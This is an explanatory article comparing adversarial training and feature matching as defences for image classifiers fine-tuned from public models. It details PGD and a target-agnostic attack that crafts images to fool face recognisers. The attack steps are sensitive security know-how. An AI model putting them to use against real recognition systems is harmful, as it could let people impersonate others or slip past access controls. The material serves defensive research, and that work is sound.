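# Adversarial Training and Feature Matching as Defences for Fine-Tuned Image Classifiers

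## Fine-tuning a public image model, and two ways to defend it

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a list of dog breeds or bird species. People who need a classifier for a new list usually download a neural network that a company or university has already trained on a very large collection of photographs, and adapt it to their own labels. The collection is most often ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The downloaded network is the *pre-trained model*, and the private classifier that results is the *transferred classifier*. Some papers call them the teacher and the student.

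Fine-tuning a public image model carries a security risk because an attacker can download the same model, find small changes to a picture that mislead it, and submit the changed picture to the private classifier. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Transfer Learning via Noisy Feature Distillation*, compare two defences against this attack. One is adversarial training, which adds pictures altered in this way to the training data. The other trains a network from random weights and pushes its internal features towards those of the pre-trained model.

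### The feature extractor and the linear layer

A classifier of this kind consists of a feature extractor and a linear layer. The extractor is a long stack of layers, mostly convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), and it turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. The linear layer computes a score for each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the products. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. If f(x, θ) denotes the features that an extractor with weights θ produces from an image x, and W denotes the weights of the linear layer, then the scores are f(x, θ)W.

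Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss. For classification, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

ResNet-18, a small and common network, has 11,689,512 weights and produces 512 features per image. To adapt it, a developer replaces the last layer, which sorts images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with a new one that starts with random weights. For 120 breeds of dog, the new layer needs 512 × 120 = 61,440 weights, about half a per cent of the whole network's total. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) leaves the 512 features as they are and trains only a new linear layer, on 30 images, to tell cats from trucks. He adds that ImageNet already contains cats and several kinds of vehicle, so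 this small example makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

Datasets for specialised tasks are often small relative to the networks trained on them. Stanford Dogs, one of the five datasets that Chin and colleagues use, has 100 training images for each of its 120 breeds, and the Oxford flower dataset has 20 for each of 102 kinds. A network with eleven million adjustable weights can memorise a few thousand images without learning anything that generalises to new ones. More labels would help, but in fields such as medical imaging they have to come from experts, as Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2026) point out in *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification*. Starting from ImageNet weights relies on the assumption, stated by Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, that the pre-trained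 model extracts generic features that are at least partly relevant to the new task and that could not be learned from the scarce new data alone.

The assumption still holds up well, though not everywhere. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for classifying infrastructure in satellite images, found that a strong pre-trained model with a small labelled dataset beat a randomly initialised network with a large one. Kornblith, Shlens and Le, in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), found that starting from ImageNet weights usually gave higher accuracy than random initialisation, but that on some datasets the gap was small. When the new images look nothing like ImageNet's, the inherited weights can even hurt performance, an effect Davila and colleagues discuss as negative transfer.

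### Five ways to train on the new task

Chin and colleagues write five training methods as versions of one objective, which training makes as small as it can:

L(θ, W) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ( f(xᵢ, θ)W, yᵢ ) + R(θ, θ₀, xᵢ) ] + β‖W‖²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th of n training images and its label, ℓ is the task loss, and θ₀ denotes the pre-trained model's extractor weights. Squared double bars denote a sum of squares. R is the regulariser, a penalty that does not depend on the labels and steers training towards one kind of solution among the many that fit the data. The last term keeps the new linear layer's weights small, and Chin and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their experiments. All the methods start the linear layer from random weights, so they differ only in how they treat the extractor.

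| Method | Extractor starts from | Training changes | Penalty R on the extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | pre-trained weights θ₀ | W only | none |
| Fine-tuning | pre-trained weights θ₀ | θ and W | none |
| L2-SP | pre-trained weights θ₀ | θ and W | λ‖θ − θ₀‖² |
| DELTA | pre-trained weights θ₀ | θ and W | λ Σₗ (1/nₗ)‖fₗ(x, θ) − fₗ(x, θ₀)‖² |
| Re-training | random weights | θ and W | none |

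The linear classifier, also known as linear probing, uses the public extractor unchanged. It takes little compute, and how well it works depends on how well ImageNet's features suit the new labels. Fine-tuning, as used here, updates all the weights, though some papers also use the term for updating only the upper layers. Its weakness is that only the starting point and early stopping keep the network close to the pretrained model. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine observed that some weights drift far from their initial values and that useful features are lost in the process.

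Their remedy was L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Weight decay, the usual penalty in deep learning, grows with each weight's squared distance from zero, which makes little sense when the weight began at a useful value. L2-SP uses the squared distance from the pre-trained value instead. If a weight starts at 0.8 and training leaves it there, the weight decay penalty is 0.64 and the L2-SP penalty is zero. If training moves it to 0.5, the weight decay penalty falls to 0.25 and the L2-SP penalty rises to 0.09. The new linear layer has no counterpart in the pre-trained model, so it has a separate, ordinary penalty. Davila and colleagues still use L2-SP as a baseline in 2026, alongside linear probing and full fine-tuning.

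*DELTA* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) penalises changes in what the network computes instead of changes in its weights. Li, Xiong and colleagues argued that two networks can behave alike without having similar weights, so a penalty on weights restricts more than it needs to. For example, suppose a network uses the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights and offsets of one layer and halving the weights that receive its output doesn't change what any later layer computes, yet L2-SP would penalise the change heavily.

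DELTA therefore feeds each training image through both networks and penalises the difference between their internal outputs. In the table, fₗ is the output of layer l and nₗ is the number of values in that output. Dividing by nₗ keeps large layers from dominating the penalty. Chin and colleagues compare only the last layer of each stage (a ResNet has four). The original method also weights each filter for each image, according to how much the loss rises when that filter is turned off. Chin and colleagues leave out these attention weights, and "DELTA" below means their simpler version. Other papers call the same penalty feature matching or feature distillation.

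Re-training reuses only the network design of the pre-trained model. Researchers normally include it as a baseline to show how much the pre-trained weights help. In a security comparison, it also shows how a classifier fares when it shares no weights or features with the model the attacker has.

DELTA's penalty depends on the pre-trained model's outputs, which a network can learn to approximate from any starting point, including a random one. A penalty on weights suits a random start much less well, because a strong penalty pulls the network towards the weights that the attacker has downloaded. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine cite an experiment in which Grachten and Chacón applied the L2-SP penalty from random weights and concluded that it behaved much like learning from scratch.

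### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical to a human. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) introduced the term. It also reported that images that fooled one network often fooled others, even ones trained on different data, which matters a great deal for public models.

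The usual limit on how much an attacker may change an image is the ℓ∞ (l-infinity) perturbation budget, written ε. The attacker may alter every pixel at once, but may not change any single pixel value by more than ε. If δ is the full set of changes, this means ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest entry in δ.

Chin and colleagues allow a perturbation budget of 0.1 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, as they do in most software. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget equals 25.5 levels. That is large compared with the best-known early example, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's answer with a perturbation of one level, or about 0.004.

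Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such a small change can matter. Suppose a class's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, of which a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528. If every weight has size 0.01, an attacker can raise the score by moving each value one level (1/255), up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Together, these changes raise the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. In a classifier that turns scores into probabilities in the standard way, that multiplies the odds of the class by more than 350. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the score by only about 0.015. For small changes to the input, real networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same argument to apply.

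Random weights do not protect a network by themselves. Daniely and Mehalel prove that convolutional networks with random, untrained weights have adversarial examples at nearly the smallest distance possible, and that a single gradient step finds them. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a smooth activation and layers that do not widen much. So if a classifier trained from random weights resists an attack, it is probably because the attacker built the attack on a different network.

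### Projected gradient descent

To find the harmful direction for each pixel, the attacker computes a gradient: for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises when that value goes up. The same calculation that trains a network supplies it, with the weights held still and the image left free to move. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns the image to the budget after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

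xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, y is the correct label, ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π is the projection. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is simple clipping. Any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest allowed value, and in practice the software also keeps every value between 0 and 1.

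With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, a pixel value that was 0.500 in the original photograph may end anywhere from 0.400 to 0.600. If the attack has brought it to 0.595 and the gradient there is +2.3, the sign is +1, so the step moves the value to 0.605 and the projection cuts it back to 0.600. A gradient of −0.0004 would have lowered the value to 0.585, because the update uses only the sign of the gradient. The attack updates all 150,528 values at once, for perhaps a few dozen steps, often from a random starting point inside the budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for judging defences.

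The gradient in the update depends on θ, so running PGD requires the weights of some network. An attacker who has the target's weights can mount a white-box attack, while one who doesn't can run PGD on the pre-trained model and hope that the resulting image also fools the transferred classifier. Shared pre-training makes this more likely to work. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that it strongly affects whether adversarial images transfer from one detector to another.

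### Stability or dissimilarity

Adversarial training is meant to keep the classifier's prediction the same under any change within the budget, whichever network the attacker used to find that change. Feature matching from random weights is meant to make the private classifier unlike the public model the attacker holds, and changes that mislead the public model should then have little effect on the private one.

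Both approaches have obvious difficulties. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) uses the name "robust fine-tuning" for fine-tuning with adversarial training, which has to make a network stable even though its starting weights may have no stability. It also has to run an attack during training, which takes extra computation. In feature matching, the random start makes the new network differ from the public one, but the matching penalty makes the two more alike again. Chin and colleagues' full method, Renofeation, adds dropout and weight averaging to reduce that similarity.

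A developer with a few thousand labelled images and a public pre-trained model therefore has to weigh clean accuracy, attack success rate and the computation that training takes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Attack success rate is the share of those correctly classified images that it gets wrong after the attacker alters them. Which of the two defences lowers the attack success rate more, and how much does it reduce clean accuracy and add to the computation?

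## The attacker who knows only the public model

Security researchers judge a defence against a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, may change and wants. In *Renofeation*, the revised version of their 2020 paper, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2021) test every training method against the same attacker. This attacker has the pre-trained model's architecture and all its weights, θ₀, and knows or guesses that the developer started from that model, but does not have the transferred classifier's weights, training images or outputs. The attacker may change each pixel value of a photograph by up to the perturbation budget, and succeeds if the classifier then gives any wrong label.

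Two other kinds of attacker are common in the literature. A white-box attacker has the private classifier's weights. A query-based attacker has no weights but can send the classifier many images and read its scores. ZOO, a well-known query-based attack, estimates the gradient by moving one pixel value at a time slightly up and down and comparing the scores. At two queries per value, one complete estimate for a 224 by 224 colour image would take 301,056 queries.

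| Attacker | Pre-trained weights | Private classifier's weights | Private classifier's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-model attacker | yes | no | no |
| Query-based attacker | not needed | no | yes, usually for many images |
| White-box attacker | yes, if useful | yes | yes |

Limiting how many images each user may submit makes query-based attacks harder, but it does little against an attacker who prepares an image in advance and submits it once. Keeping the choice of pre-trained model secret may not help much either, because developers tend to choose from a short list. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, note that a Google Cloud tutorial suggested Inception V3 as a starting point, and that Microsoft's toolkit suggested ResNet-18 for tasks such as classifying flowers. An attacker who isn't sure which model was used can prepare one image for each popular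 model.

### Driving a single neuron

Earlier attacks on transfer learning needed at least one sample picture from the class the attacker wanted to imitate. The attacker altered another picture until its features in the public model resembled those of the sample. Rezaei and Liu considered systems that recognise people by face or voice, where an attacker with such a sample could often just use the sample itself. Their attack needs only the pre-trained model.

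The attack exploits the new linear layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the values in the penultimate layer (the last layer of the extractor). An ordinary photograph gives many neurons in that layer moderate values, but a single enormous value can affect a score as much as all of those together. The attacker therefore looks for an image that gives one neuron a value such as 1000 and all the others zero. The classifier will pick whichever class has the largest weight on that neuron, but the attacker doesn't know in advance which class that will be.

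Suppose a private classifier has two classes, Anna and Ben, and its weights on the chosen neuron are 0.03 for Anna and 0.01 for Ben. If that neuron has a value of 1000 and every other neuron is at zero, Anna's score is 30 and Ben's is 10. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which for two classes depend only on the difference between the scores. Here the difference is 20, so Anna's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²⁰) and Ben's is about two in a billion.

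A value of 20 on the same neuron would produce scores of 0.6 and 0.2 and a probability of only 60% for Anna. The attacker needs a value of about 230 to reach 99%. The probabilities depend on the gap between the weights, so weights of −0.01 and −0.03 would produce the same results. If the weights were 0.020 and 0.018, a value of 1000 would give Anna only 88%.

To make such an image, the attacker runs the following procedure on the public extractor, F:

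1. Choose a neuron i and write down a list of target values Y, with 1000 in position i and zero everywhere else.
2. Feed the current image X through F and compute a loss that measures how far its features are from the targets.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels and move the image a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then submit the image. If the system does not accept it, start again with another neuron.

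The loss is

L(X) = γ (F(X)ᵢ − Yᵢ)² + β Σₗ≠ᵢ [ max(0, F(X)ₗ − Yₗ) ]²

where γ and β set the relative importance of the two parts. Rezaei and Liu used γ = 1 and β = 0.01, and repeated the steps 50,000 times for each image. A chosen neuron at 400 adds 360,000 to the loss, while another neuron at 30 adds only 9. A neuron at −15 adds nothing, because the network's own ReLU will turn that value into zero anyway. Rezaei and Liu found that an ordinary squared error, which would also penalise the −15, was very inefficient and sometimes failed to produce a working image at all.

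Steps 1 to 3 do not involve the private classifier. The attacker can craft a collection of images for a popular model once and try it on every classifier built from that model, which is why Rezaei and Liu call the attack target-agnostic. The attacker uses information from the target only in step 4, to see whether the image got through.

### Results on face recognition

Rezaei and Liu tested the attack on VGG Face, a public network trained to recognise 2,622 people. Its penultimate layer has 4,096 neurons, so the procedure can make at most 4,096 different images from one starting picture. They froze the extractor and trained new final layers to recognise between 5 and 20 people from a public collection of face photographs. For 5, 10 and 15 people, they repeated the experiment 50 times with different random choices of people.

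They counted a crafted image as effective if the classifier assigned it to any of the people with more than 99% confidence. With five people, 87.82% of the images were effective. The table shows their results for training sets with the same number of photographs of each person.

| People to recognise | Clean accuracy | Crafted images accepted at 99% confidence | Average attempts to trigger every person at least once |
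|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.12% | 87.82% | 48 |
| 10 | 98.43% | 83.07% | 150 |
| 15 | 97.16% | 82.05% | 323 |
| 20 | 96.87% | 79.16% | 413 |

The decline from 87.82% to 79.16% is consistent with the two-class example. With more classes, the two largest weights on a neuron are more likely to be close together, which keeps the winning class below 99%. Even so, with 20 people, about four in five images worked on the first try. An attacker who needs to pass as one particular person has a harder task, especially if the system has few photographs of that person. When some people had more photographs than others, triggering all 20 took 2,836 attempts.

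For comparison, ordinary photographs of strangers passed the same 99% test 12.60% of the time, so the five-person classifier was already too confident about faces it had not been trained on. The ZOO attack reached 76.12% after Rezaei and Liu tuned it, but it needed 1,036,800 queries to the private classifier, while their own attack needed one.

The starting image hardly mattered in Rezaei and Liu's test on a single five-person classifier. The classifier accepted more than 97% of the crafted images whether the attack started from a blank image, random noise or a photograph of a face. The attack did not limit how much the pixels could change, so the finished image did not have to resemble the starting one. A camera at an unattended gate might accept such an image, but a person could notice that something was wrong with it.

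These experiments mostly left the public extractor unchanged, which is the best case for the attacker. Rezaei and Liu also retrained more of its layers while the attacker kept using the original public version. The attack became less effective as more layers changed, but it still worked, and they concluded that retraining more layers is not an effective defence. Adding more new layers on top did little to stop the attack. With three new layers instead of one, 85.67% of the images still passed, and clean accuracy fell from 99.12% to 95.46%.

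### Checks that catch the attack

The huge activation that makes the attack work also makes it easy to detect. Rezaei and Liu found that for ordinary face photographs, the largest value in the penultimate layer averaged 23.86 and never exceeded 47.22. A system that rejects any image with a value above about 50 would catch images crafted to reach 1000.

The attacker could respond by aiming for a lower value, but then most of the images fail. With a target of 200, only 0.27% passed the 99% test, and with a target of 50, fewer than one in 100,000 did. In the example of Anna and Ben, a value of 50 gives Anna only 73%. Some genuine faces may also have unusually large values, and the check would make the system refuse them.

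The developer can also add a reject class for "none of these people" and train it on photographs of strangers. This stopped all ordinary photographs of strangers, but 78.24% of the crafted images still passed. Adding more photographs to the reject class reduced that share to 41.40% at best, while clean accuracy dropped to 87.72%. Rezaei and Liu had more success with the extreme value machine, a classifier that models how the features of real images are distributed instead of taking a weighted sum. It rejected every crafted image, with a clean accuracy of 95.60%, but accepted 7.38% of random strangers.

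### The same attack within a budget

Chin and colleagues adapted the attack to ordinary image classification. They start from a real test photograph, limit the change to each pixel value, and take 40 PGD steps in place of 50,000 unrestricted ones. They then give the altered photograph to the transferred classifier and record whether its label is wrong. In the notation used for PGD earlier, the update is

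xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xᵗ) ) )

where L now measures the distance between the public model's features and the attacker's targets. The sign before α is a minus because the attacker wants to reduce this distance, whereas ordinary PGD increases the classification loss. The correct label y has disappeared from the formula, and so has the linear layer W. The attacker needs neither.

Within a small budget, the attacker is unlikely to push a feature anywhere near 1000, so a target that high mainly sets the direction of the attack. Suppose the chosen feature and one other feature both have the value 2. The derivative of the squared error is −1,996 for the chosen feature and 4 for the other, even before β makes the second number smaller. The attack therefore raises the chosen feature as far as the budget allows and gives little weight to the rest. The resulting values may well be within the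 normal range, so a cap on activations that works against the original attack could fail against the adapted one.

A moderate rise in the chosen feature can change the label. If the correct class leads by 2.0 points and the runner-up's weight on that feature is larger by 0.2, raising the feature by more than 10 puts the runner-up ahead. But if the correct class has the largest weight on the feature, the same rise increases its lead. An attacker who knows only the public model cannot check which will happen, so the attack can fail even on a linear classifier that uses the public extractor unchanged.

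Fine-tuning also changes the extractor, so raising a feature in the public model may not raise it equally in the private one. Chin and colleagues found that the attack still deceives classifiers fine-tuned end to end. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, offer an explanation: the new dataset is usually small, and training on it hardly changes the weights irrelevant to the new task, so the weaknesses associated with those weights remain. Zhang, Sang and colleagues, in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, likewise observed that fine-tuned classifiers inherit vulnerability to adversarial images from the pre-trained model.

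### Two versions of the budget

The 2020 version of Chin and colleagues' paper gives the perturbation budget as 0.1 and the revised version gives it as 0.4, yet the tables of results are identical. If both numbers refer to colour values between 0 and 1, the stated budget rose from 25.5 to 102 levels out of 255.

With a budget of 25.5 levels, an attacker can change a mid-grey value of 128 to anything between about 103 and 153. With a budget of 0.4, or 102 levels, the range is 26 to 230. The larger budget would also let an attacker turn any photograph whose colour values all lie between 0.1 and 0.9 into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly. Much work on adversarial images uses budgets of 8 or 16 levels, so even 25.5 is generous to the attacker.

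The results did not change, so the new number does not describe new experiments. At least one version may contain a mistake, or the two numbers may use different scales. Software usually normalises an image before it enters an ImageNet network by subtracting an average colour and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. A change of 0.4 measured after normalisation equals about 0.09 before it, or 23 levels, which is close to the 25.5 levels of the 2020 version. This would reconcile the two papers, but it is a guess. If 0.1 was also measured after normalisation, the real budget was under 6 levels.

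| Stated budget | Levels if colours run from 0 to 1 | Levels if measured after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5 | about 6 |
| 0.4 | 102 | about 23 |

The results make 102 levels the least plausible reading. Classifiers trained from random weights kept their correct answer on more than 94% of the altered images, which would be surprising if every pixel value could change by 40% of its range.

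The uncertainty matters a good deal when comparing these attack success rates with those of other papers, or when judging whether a person would notice the altered images. A success rate of 70% would be alarming at 6 levels and much less so at 102. Results at the smaller budget would also not show how well each method resists a larger one. The uncertainty matters less when comparing the training methods with each other, because all of them faced the same attack.

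### Reading the attack success rate

Chin and colleagues report the attack success rate (ASR) as a share of the test images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. Leaving out images it already gets wrong is sensible, since the attacker did not cause those errors, but it means that the ASR alone does not show whether a classifier is any good. A classifier that labels every picture "beagle" has an ASR of zero, because no change to a picture can alter its output, but its clean accuracy would be 0.8% on a test set with equally many pictures of 120 breeds.

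In a less extreme case, classifier A labels 800 of 1,000 clean test images correctly and has an ASR of 50%, while classifier B labels 420 correctly and has an ASR of 5%. After the attack, A still labels 400 correctly and B labels 399. B's ASR is a tenth of A's, but B is no more useful under attack and far less accurate without one. Multiplying clean accuracy by (1 − ASR) gives the share of all test images that a classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack, which is often called robust accuracy.

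The classifiers' ASRs are also hard to compare because each is measured on a different set of images, the ones that classifier labels correctly. An accurate classifier gets many hard images right, often by such a narrow margin that a small change can easily reverse the answer, while a weak classifier may get only the easy images right. Part of the difference between two success rates can therefore reflect which images were counted. Testing both classifiers on the images that both label correctly would remove this effect.

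A low ASR can also mean that the attack was poorly suited to the classifier, and a white-box attacker might still find small changes that fool it. Some of the successes may be unrelated to the chosen neuron, because random noise of the same size would also change a few labels. A trial with random noise would show how many labels change without targeting the neuron.

Rezaei and Liu's 87.82% is the share of crafted images that a face recogniser accepts with high confidence, regardless of whose face the image started from. It can't be compared with the ASR, which counts any wrong label, whatever the classifier's confidence.

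### Five datasets and five baselines

Chin and colleagues ran the attack on five image collections, which between them cover animals, plants, places and human activities.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 120 breeds | 12,000 | 8,580 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 200 species | 5,994 | 5,794 |
| Stanford 40 Actions | 40 activities | 4,000 | 5,532 |
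| MIT Indoor Scenes | 67 kinds of room or building | 5,360 | 1,340 |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 kinds | 2,040 | 6,149 |

Some of the datasets are much closer to ImageNet than others. The pictures in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so an ImageNet model may have been trained on many of them, possibly including test images. ImageNet also has 59 classes of birds, as Qi and colleagues point out. A classifier that starts from random weights must learn to distinguish 200 bird species using only about 30 pictures of each. The gap in clean accuracy between DELTA and re-training is therefore partly due to the choice of datasets.

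On ResNet-18, DELTA had the best clean accuracy of the five training methods, but it preserves the features that the attacker manipulates. Its mean ASR across the five datasets was 74.27%, so even without access to the private classifier, the attacker made it mislabel almost three in four of the images it had labelled correctly.

Re-training had a mean ASR of 5.54%, less than a thirteenth of DELTA's, but its clean accuracy was much lower. The two classifiers share an architecture and learn from the same images, so the difference in ASR is good evidence that the weakness the attack exploits comes from the pre-trained model. It is weaker evidence of how much of the weakness comes from there, because the re-trained classifiers also classified fewer clean images correctly, and those were probably easier ones.

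If every image is attacked, a re-trained classifier can give more correct answers than a DELTA classifier, despite its lower clean accuracy. At the mean attack success rates, the DELTA classifier keeps about 26% of its correct answers and the re-trained one keeps about 94%. Re-training is therefore better as long as its clean accuracy is more than 27% of DELTA's. If DELTA labels 80% of clean images correctly, the re-trained classifier needs to label only about 22% correctly.

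Most systems receive mainly ordinary images, so the more vulnerable classifier can still be the more accurate one overall. For example, if a DELTA classifier has 80% clean accuracy and a re-trained one has 50% (both figures are made up for illustration), and an attacker has altered a share p of the incoming images, their overall accuracies are 0.80 × (1 − 0.7427p) and 0.50 × (1 − 0.0554p). These are equal when p is about 0.53, and below that share the DELTA classifier makes fewer mistakes. Counting mistakes isn't the right measure for every system, because one altered image that opens a locked door may matter more than a hundred misnamed flowers.

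## Adversarial training during fine-tuning

Unlike re-training, adversarial training keeps the pre-trained weights. Before each update, the developer attacks the current classifier by altering training images to make it mislabel them, then trains it to give the altered images their correct labels.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues write the aim as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

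θ stands for all the classifier's weights, including those of the linear layer, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can produce on an image. For the outer minimum, training adjusts the weights to make the average of this highest loss as small as possible.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a clean photograph and 0.01 on the worst altered copy. The loss is 0.105 on the clean photograph and 4.6 on the altered copy. Adversarial training uses the loss on the altered copy, so this photograph changes the weights much more than it would in ordinary training, which uses the clean loss.

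Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the developer approximates it with PGD, then treats the altered image as fixed and computes the gradient for the weights as usual. This shortcut is supported by Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the maximum of a smooth function equals the gradient at the maximising point. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, because ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

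### The training loop

For a classifier that starts from pre-trained weights, the loop is as follows:

1. Load the pre-trained extractor and attach a new linear layer with random weights.
2. Take a batch of training images, for example 128, with their correct labels.
3. Move each image to a random point within the perturbation budget.
4. Take K PGD steps on each image, using the gradients of the current classifier.
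5. Compute the cross-entropy on the altered images with their correct labels, and update the weights once.
6. Discard the altered images and return to step 2 with the next batch.

The attack has to run again each time training uses an image, because an altered image that misled the classifier before an update may not mislead it afterwards. A set of adversarial images prepared before training would soon lose most of its value.

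Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in 10 classes, a wide ResNet reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues also found that some small networks that learned well from clean images gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

### Why the attacker's network does not matter

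The inner maximum covers every change within the budget, whether the attacker finds it by using the public model, by querying the private classifier, or by luck. The classifier always chooses a label with a probability above one half, which corresponds to a loss below ln 2, or about 0.693. If the highest possible loss for an image is below this, no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer.

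In practice the protection is weaker, because PGD may miss the worst change and a low loss on training images does not guarantee a low loss on new ones. To see how much PGD misses, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. Another gradient-based attack is therefore unlikely to do much better, though a worse change could still exist.

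The CIFAR-10 network was trained using seven-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255, then tested on images from several sources.

| Network used to make the altered images | Accuracy of the adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.3% |
| Copy with ordinary training, 7 steps | 86.0% |
| Separate copy with adversarial training, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| The classifier itself, 7 steps | 50.0% |
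| The classifier itself, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The second row usually applies to an attacker who has only a public model, since most public models have had ordinary training. The drop in accuracy from 87.3% to 86.0% corresponds to an attack success rate of about 1.5%, compared with about 48% for the strongest white-box attack in the table. Such an attacker may do better against a classifier fine-tuned from the public model, because the classifier starts from that model's weights.

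Mądry and colleagues point out that training on images crafted on other networks does not give the same protection, because a white-box attacker can still run PGD on the classifier itself. The objective also does not cover changes larger than the training budget, so a classifier trained for changes of up to 8 levels may fail against the 25.5 levels allowed under one reading of Chin and colleagues' attack.

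### What the attack steps cost

An ordinary update takes one forward pass, which computes the classifier's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each PGD step adds one more of each. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with K PGD steps per update takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training.

Iteration counts don't show this difference. If two runs each make 30,000 updates, ordinary training needs 30,000 forward and backward passes, while training with seven PGD steps per batch needs 240,000. In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with seven PGD steps took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long.

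The K + 1 rule is only approximate, because some backward passes compute more than others. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of time, passing gradients back through the layers takes another, and computing gradients for the weights takes a third. A full fine-tuning update needs all three, but an attack step skips the third because it does not change the weights. Training just the linear layer needs little more than a forward pass. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) reports times that fit this rough count for a Swin transformer, a large image network, on Caltech256, a collection of images of everyday objects.

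| Weights trained | Attack steps per batch | Rough count | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 3 units | 2.26 hours |
| All | 1 | 5 units | 3.86 hours |
| All | 7 | 17 units | 13.50 hours |
| Linear layer only | 0 | 1 unit | 0.71 hours |
| Linear layer only | 1 | 3 units | 2.33 hours |
| Linear layer only | 7 | 15 units | 11.98 hours |

Seven attack steps made full fine-tuning 6.0 times slower and linear probing 16.9 times slower. Freezing the extractor therefore saves little time in adversarial training, because the attack still requires gradients back to the pixels.

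With existing defences, the developer also typically has to repeat adversarial fine-tuning for each new task, even when all the classifiers start from the same public model (*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, 2026).

### Cheaper attacks and sudden collapse

Shafahi and colleagues made adversarial training faster by using each backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the pixels, then updating both at once. Their method trains on each batch m times in a row, so that each image gets several attack steps, and divides the number of passes through the dataset by m. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, and the network labelled 46.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Ordinary seven-step adversarial training took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.8%.

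Another option is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. It often works badly for networks that start from random weights. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8 levels. Accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). The network still resisted FGSM and its clean accuracy rose, so the problem did not show in the training figures.

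A single-step attack such as FGSM tests only one point for each image, at a fixed distance in the direction of the gradient. The network can lower its training loss by classifying that point correctly while still misclassifying nearby points. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows a collapsed network that FGSM fools easily with a change of 2 levels but much less often with a change of 6. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it can find misclassified points that FGSM misses.

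*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a warning sign shortly before the collapse, when the attack starts to lower the loss on a few images instead of raising it. These images are easier than the originals, and training on them does not improve stability.

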